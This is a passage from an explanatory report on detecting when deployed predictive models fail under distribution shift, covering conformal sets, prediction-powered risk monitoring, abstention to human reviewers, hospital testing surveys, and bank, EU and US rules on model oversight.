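Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent to four possible payment terms for an order. To set a limit, the operator scores past cases that were not used to fit the model. Each score is the sum of the probabilities from the most likely answer down to the correct one, so a case with the probabilities above would score 0.85 if the second answer was correct. With 99 such cases and a target of 90 percent, the limit is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose running total is within the limit. If the limit is 0.90, the set for this order contains the first two payment terms.

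The guarantee assumes exchangeability: every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling within the limit. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. But the 90 percent is an average over all cases. The sets could contain the right answer for 95 percent of cases in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for only 45 percent of the rest.

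### Eight supply-chain tasks during COVID-19

Each model in Lee's January 2026 study predicted one detail of a business order. The models learned from records dated before February 2020. Lee set the limits for a 90 percent hit rate using data from February to July 2020, then tested the models on later orders. The table shows the average hit rates over 50 training runs.

| Detail predicted | Hit rate, February to July 2020 | Hit rate after July 2020 | Share of importance in the top input |
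|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 29% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 24% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Exchangeability failed because the later orders differed from the ones that set the limits. Three standard tests, including the PSI, detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with the damage. The rank correlations were at most 0.19, where 1 would mean that a test ranked the tasks exactly by damage. One test, a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones, scored above 99.9 percent on every task, including the sales office, where the hit rate hardly changed.

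The PSI's alarms are less informative than they seem, because Lee counted any value above 0.002, a fiftieth of the usual cut-off, as an alarm. A higher cut-off might have produced fewer alarms, but the correlation was so weak that the PSI would still have been little help in finding the models that failed.

The models for the shipping condition and the sales group relied mainly on the order's document number, and almost no document numbers occurred in both periods. The sales office model relied on the sales organisation, whose values mostly stayed the same. But new document numbers can't be the whole explanation, because Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019, when the numbers were presumably also new, and no hit rate fell by more than 2 points.

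The three worst models became more confident as they failed. An operator who watched only their confidence would have concluded that they were improving.

Lee proposes measuring before deployment how much a model depends on its most important input, as a percentage. This percentage had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the losses in the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight datasets from other fields. It is less convincing as a warning rule. With a cut-off of 40 percent, it flagged the sales office model, and it caught only one of the two failures among the added datasets. It also worked poorly for random forests and neural networks.

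Operators can also keep adjusting the limit as true outcomes arrive. In Lee's tests, this raised the hit rates of the three worst models by 48 to 72 points, but mostly by making the sets too large to use. The sets for the sales group contained 74 to 89 percent of the 459 possible answers.

### Monitoring with a few true outcomes

To find out whether errors have increased, an operator needs true outcomes, which are often scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose stretching a small number of them with guesses from a second model. Their method has six steps:

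1. Before deployment, measure the model's error on cases from normal conditions, and calculate an upper bound on its true normal error.
2. At each later step, obtain the true outcomes for a few randomly drawn current cases, and collect a larger number of cases without outcomes.
3. Use a second model, or the deployed model itself, to guess the outcomes of all these cases.
4. Estimate the current error from the guesses, and correct the estimate using the cases with true outcomes.
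5. Average the estimates over all steps so far, and subtract a margin for chance to get a lower bound.
6. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 by more than a tolerance set in advance.

Step 4 is what makes the guesses safe to use. Let ℓ be the error on a case, *y* its true outcome and *ỹ* the guess. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_j),\tilde y_j)}_{\text{cases without outcomes}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),\tilde y_i)\big]}_{\text{correction from true outcomes}}$$

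Suppose the error rate based on guessed outcomes is 6 percent among 1,000 cases without known outcomes. Among 100 cases with known outcomes, the guessed rate is 5 percent but the true rate is 9 percent. The guessed rate was 4 points too low in those 100 cases, so we add 4 points to the 6 percent and estimate 10 percent. Bad guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because the correction removes their average error.

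Zhang and colleagues prove that if the average error never exceeds the normal error by more than the tolerance, the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm stays below a level the operator chooses. This holds however long the monitor runs and however poor the guesses are. In most of their experiments the level was 25 percent, which is high. The theorem doesn't limit how many real failures the monitor misses or how long it takes to detect one.

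The experiments show that the delay can be long. Each step had 16 cases, only one of them with a true outcome. In an image-recognition test with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600, and the monitor that used both true outcomes and guesses raised an alarm at about step 760, about 2,560 cases later. A monitor that used only the true outcomes took until about step 800, and one that used no true outcomes raised no alarm during the test. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the guesses and step 530 without them. The guesses therefore shortened the delay by 20 percent in the first test and 12 percent in the second.

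Part of the delay comes from averaging over the model's whole history. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 percent for 1,000 steps, then 20 percent, and the tolerance is a rise of 5 points. Even if the operator knows every outcome, the average doesn't pass 10 percent until 500 steps after the change. The operator could restart the average every quarter, but each restart would create another chance of a false alarm.

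The method works when few outcomes are available, but not when they arrive late or are known only for a selected group of cases, because every step needs outcomes for a random sample of current cases. A lender whose loans run for three years has no final outcomes for this month's applicants, and a bail court has none for the defendants it jails. A welfare office that investigates a small random sample of applications would meet the requirement.

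### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Some operators limit the damage through abstention, which means the model decides only when its confidence is high and a person handles the other cases. This safeguard fails if the model's confidence stops matching its accuracy. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model sorts customer messages and sends a message to a person when its confidence is below 90 percent. After a service outage, complaints rise from one in ten messages to four in ten.

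Suppose the messages that the model sorts itself have the same mix, and it missorts 2 percent of ordinary messages and 20 percent of complaints. Its error rate then rises from 3.8 to 9.2 percent, although no single message looks unusual and the model is as confident about each one as before.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether monitors detect such a change. Two small language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, chose among fixed options such as news topics. Each test stream had 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 with different topic frequencies. Detectors based on the model's confidence, or on how far each text was from familiar ones, caught at most 1 percent of these changes. A test of how often the model had picked each option in the last 50 cases caught 95 percent with the smaller model and 99 percent with the larger one, after about 36 cases.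 It raised false alarms in 6 and 10 percent of the streams without a shift.

An operator can test for shift without true outcomes, for example by calculating the population stability index (PSI) of the model's outputs instead of its inputs. A shift detected this way is not necessarily harmful. Saeed and colleagues write that the shift they studied did not reduce accuracy, but they compare accuracy at sorting news with average accuracy on a harder group of tasks. Before any further training, the larger model classified 92.3 percent of news stories correctly when the mix of topics was moderately uneven and 86.3 percent when it was very uneven.

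After training the models further on ordinary cases, they also tested rules for when to abstain. The rules based on the highest probability and on a learned uncertainty score were meant to keep the error rate among answered cases at or below 10 percent. The conformal rule produces a set of possible answers and answers only when the set contains a single option. Its sets are meant to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time, which doesn't limit the error rate among the cases it answers. The table covers nine kinds of shift and three training runs, or 27 tests per model. The tests reuse the same cases, so they are not independent.

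| Basis for abstaining | Smaller model: cases answered | Error among those | Tests above 10% error | Larger model: cases answered | Error among those | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 | 56% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Conformal set with one answer | 54% | 24.5% | 14 | 74% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 | 56% | 4.8% | 3 |

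The learned score also uses the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. It did best, but its average error was below the target only because the model passed about half of the cases or more to a person. For some shifts, no threshold would have helped. When the smaller model sorted bank queries into 77 types, even the 5 percent of answers it was most confident about were often wrong. In most runs with a target of 5 percent error, Saeed and colleagues' full method could not establish a safe threshold, so it passed every case to a person.

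An operator therefore needs enough staff to handle a sudden rise in cases passed to them. The staff also have to do better than the model on these cases, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not when they overrode a score.

The best way to correct a model's confidence is to recalibrate it on cases with known outcomes. Iqbal and colleagues tested a correction that estimates the new frequencies without known outcomes. For a commercial model called Jev, it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where the gap was largest. Recalibrating on known outcomes reduced the gap much further. Jev's confidence was already off by about 10 and 28 points on those datasets before any shift, so an operator who only looked for changes would have missed the larger problem.

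### How many hospitals check

Surveys of US hospitals give the best available picture of how often operators test models on their own data. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues found that about 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that had built their own models tested more often than those using models from their records software vendor.

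More recently, ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. The table gives the share of those hospitals that made each check.

| Check | At least some models | Most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% |

Testing may not have improved as sharply after the earlier study as these figures suggest. In the 2023 survey, ASTP found that 63 percent of hospitals had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Those shares are close to Nong and colleagues' results, so the two studies may have used similar definitions. On that basis, the share checking for accuracy rose by 8 points in a year and the share checking for bias by 13.

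The survey answers probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only 51 percent of hospitals responded in 2024, usually through the person who knew most about their information technology. Among respondents whose hospitals used predictive models, 15 percent didn't know whether the hospital had checked any for accuracy, and 21 percent didn't know whether it had checked any for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked what proportion of models the hospital had evaluated on its own data. A hospital could therefore count a single AUROC calculation as a check for accuracy, even though the AUROC of the first Epic sepsis model depended heavily on which scores the hospital included.

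### What monitoring cannot detect

A monitor that compares current errors with those at launch can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If a model has missed most cases in a small group since launch, its error rate stays stable and the monitor raises no alert. Testing that group separately can reveal the fault, but only if someone thinks to do it and the group is large enough to give a reliable error rate.

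Monitoring can also mislead when the model has changed the outcomes being measured. In the hypothetical cancer hospital, the AUROC rose after doctors withdrew a treatment that worked. To guard against this, a hospital could in effect continue the silent trial by hiding the scores for a randomly chosen share of patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients.

A wrong target is even harder to detect, because every method in this section that uses outcomes treats the recorded outcome as the right one to predict. With complete and immediate records of every patient's spending, monthly checks would have shown that the health cost model was accurate, while its bias against Black patients continued. Abstention would not have helped either, because high confidence in the model's cost predictions could be justified. An operator can repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison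 of scores with chronic conditions on a sample of current cases, but in another field someone first has to decide which records to use in place of chronic conditions.

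## What laws and supervisors require

The health cost model would have passed any check that compared its predictions with recorded costs. Laws and supervisors can require developers to justify a model before anyone uses it. Three sets of rules apply to models of this kind: guidance for US banks, the European Union's AI Act and data protection law, and a memorandum for US federal agencies.

| | US banks | European Union | US federal agencies |
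|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Testing | Recommended before and during use | Required before and during use | Required before and during use |
| Human oversight | Independent experts challenge the model | Trained staff can override single results | Trained staff can intervene |
| Rights of the person affected | None in the guidance | Explanation, and human review of fully automated decisions | Human review and appeal where appropriate |

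The EU column shows what the rules will require once they all apply. Most of the AI Act's duties for such models take effect in December 2027 or later.

### The 2011 guidance for US banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Known as SR 11-7, it was the main text on models for US banks for fifteen years. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into estimates, which covers everything from a simple credit score to a neural network.

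Under the guidance, model risk had two main sources. A model can contain errors, or a bank can use a sound model for something it was not built to do. Zillow was not a bank, but it took the second kind of risk when it used its public price estimate as a cash offer.

The central safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These people need competence, influence and an incentive to challenge the model. An analyst whose bonus depends on the model's launch lacks that incentive, and an analyst has no influence if nobody has to answer their reports. The supervisors did not expect a model's users to provide this challenge, because users seldom question results that favour them. For example, an insurer has little reason to question length-of-stay predictions that are too short if they save it money.

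Banks were also supposed to have each model validated, generally by people who had neither built it nor used it and had no stake in the result. Validation had three parts:

- Validators examined the model's design, including its data and assumptions.
- They monitored the model in use and reviewed it at least once a year. This included tracking overrides, because frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often mean that a model needs revision.
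- They compared predictions with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used. If outcomes took years to arrive, as with loans, they added early indicators.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but weakens or narrows the guidance in several ways:

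- **Definition.** A model is now a "complex" quantitative method. Simple arithmetic no longer counts, and neither do fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.
- **Harm.** Model risk used to mean the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation. It now means "adverse financial consequences".
- **Timing.** The yearly review is gone, and the frequency of validation depends on the model.
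- **Size.** The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- **Force.** Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The new text excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers other AI models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, and the supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

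The narrower definition of harm, which counts only the lender's own losses, matters most to borrowers. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 100 people who would have repaid, and the lender loses a profit of $300 on each. If each applicant then pays $2,000 more for a loan elsewhere, the total loss is $230,000, but the lender bears only $30,000 of it. A lender that counts only its own share has little reason to fix the model. Other laws partly protect applicants. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

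### High-risk models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, decisions on public benefits, hiring, emergency triage, and some uses in policing and courts. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Amsterdam's welfare model would probably have been high-risk because of its use, and a sepsis model could be high-risk as a medical device. House valuations and ordinary weather forecasts are on neither list.

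Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" makes it much narrower than the ban Amnesty International wants. It also applies only to predictions about individuals, so it doesn't cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries. A bail score for someone already charged would more likely be classed as high-risk than banned.

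For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

- **Article 9** requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
- **Article 10** requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting of use. The provider must examine them for bias and state its assumptions about what they measure.
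- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
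- **Article 27** requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They include public bodies, and companies that use models for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

None of these articles sets a minimum AUROC or any other fixed level of accuracy, or requires deployers to test a model on their own records before using it. A hospital could therefore rely on the accuracy its supplier declared, even though the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals.

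### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

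Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market before those dates only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that has sold one copy by then can go on selling unchanged copies to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank's credit model has no such deadline.

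This exemption could discourage providers from updating their models. It is unclear whether retraining a model on newer records counts as a significant change. If it does, a provider can avoid the duties by not retraining the model, even as its accuracy declines.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for bias. Deployers, as well as providers, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have found the fault in the health cost model without knowing each patient's race.

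### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

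In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice had to determine who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score on her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

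The court ruled in December 2023 that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The test depends on how lenders use the score in practice, regardless of their written procedures. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's cut-off. If an employee reviews every file but refuses 980, the bank is probably drawing strongly on the score. If the employee refuses 600 after checking payslips and savings, the answer is less clear. The court did not specify what percentage of refusals would meet the test.

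### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about automated decisions made about them (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome could suffice, for example that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

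Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies to most uses listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It therefore doesn't cover a sepsis model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge a wrong or discriminatory decision without such an explanation.

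It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems appears to cover Article 86 too. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

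### US federal agencies and the IRS

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For such systems, agencies must test before use, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train staff, provide human oversight, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, data quality and possible effects. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using systems that fall short.

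In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published an inspection of five high-impact uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They help the tax agency choose which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov's summary gives these results:

- Two of the five had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance, so none had an assessment made under the current memorandum.
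- Four of the five had no records of data-quality testing.
- All five used a data warehouse whose own web page advises staff not to rely on it instead of the source systems for operational decisions.

The models may be sound despite the missing records. Managers told the inspectors that their teams had checked the data and found them fit for use. But neither an outsider nor a new employee who takes over the model can confirm checks that nobody recorded. Managers also admitted that they had not made standard procedures a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

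The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. It described the systems in its reply as "currently deployed", so the order to stop using non-compliant AI seems to have had little effect. But agencies can grant waivers, so the delay may not have been a breach.

An earlier TIGTA report recommended that the IRS use its audit results to monitor and refine the models that select tax returns, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. Staff cuts make this harder. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office that fewer auditors would mean fewer audits, and so less data for training the models, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*.

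### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

M-25-21 binds only federal agencies. In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law that also covered private companies, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

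Colorado's new law covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers. It drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and its requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The remaining requirements cover transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

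This moves much of the work of finding faults from companies to the people they score. An applicant can point out that her recorded income is wrong, but she can't tell from her own refusal that the model wrongly rejects people like her twice as often as others. Finding that out requires the records of thousands of applicants.

### Can people oversee a model?

Almost all of these rules rely on human oversight, and so does Medicare's requirement that a clinician reassess a patient before an insurer ends coverage. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies assume. Research suggests that people often can't tell a good prediction from a bad one, defer to a model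 when they shouldn't, and override it when it is right.

Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight can do harm. It lets an agency adopt a doubtful model on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. When the model fails, the blame falls on a caseworker instead of on the officials who bought it or the company that sold it. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

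The results from bail courts support the first objection, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse decisions than they would have by following the score. Article 14 of the AI Act only partly addresses this objection, because staff who know that people tend to over-rely on computers may still do so themselves, especially if they have only a few minutes for each case.

The requirement is still worth keeping for two reasons. First, people catch some gross errors, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did when their software showed wrong scores. Second, a person who reviews a decision on request has information the model didn't have, such as a prescription for 16 more days of intravenous medicine. She only has to judge whether that information changes this case, which doesn't require her to predict better than the model in general.

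These reasons support review on request more strongly than routine approval of every score. For routine oversight, Green's demand for evidence is reasonable and not very hard to meet. An agency can record each override and later compare the results where outcomes are available, as in the 2011 guidance for banks.

### Which duties would catch a wrong target?

The table shows how the main duties would probably have worked for the health cost model, which predicted cost instead of need.

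| Duty | Would it have caught the problem? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring accuracy | No | The predictions matched recorded costs |
| Checking data quality | No | The cost records could be complete and correct |
| Human oversight of single cases | Rarely | Staff see one patient at a time, not the pattern |
| Testing for bias | Only with a separate measure of health | A comparison of selection rates would have seemed to favour Black patients |
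| Stating the purpose | Possibly | Someone has to compare the purpose with the target |
| Justifying proxies and assumptions | Probably | The developer has to defend cost as a measure of need |

Of the remaining rules, Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. A provider would have to write down its assumption that cost represents need, and a reviewer could then object. But the article doesn't require anyone to test the assumption against a second measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions, so a provider could record a false assumption in good faith.

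The 2011 bank guidance said that any data proxies should be "carefully identified, justified, and documented", and that independent validators should examine the model's design. The 2026 text's passage on model development recommends a clear statement of purpose and an assessment of data relevance, but no longer mentions proxies.

Impact assessments could help if they describe the model's purpose precisely. Suppose a tax agency wants to recover unpaid tax but trains a model to predict whether a return contains an error. A $50 error and a $50,000 error then count equally. This mismatch would be easy to see in an assessment that gives the purpose as "recovering the most unpaid tax per audit", but not in one that gives it as "selecting returns for audit".

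An explanation to the person affected can also reveal that a model predicts the wrong quantity, but only if it names that quantity. In the worked example about health costs, a patient with seven chronic conditions just missed a place because her predicted cost was $4,900 and the threshold was $5,000. A letter saying only that her risk score was too low gives her nothing to dispute. If the letter says that she would have qualified with a predicted cost $100 higher, she can ask why cost decides who gets a nurse.
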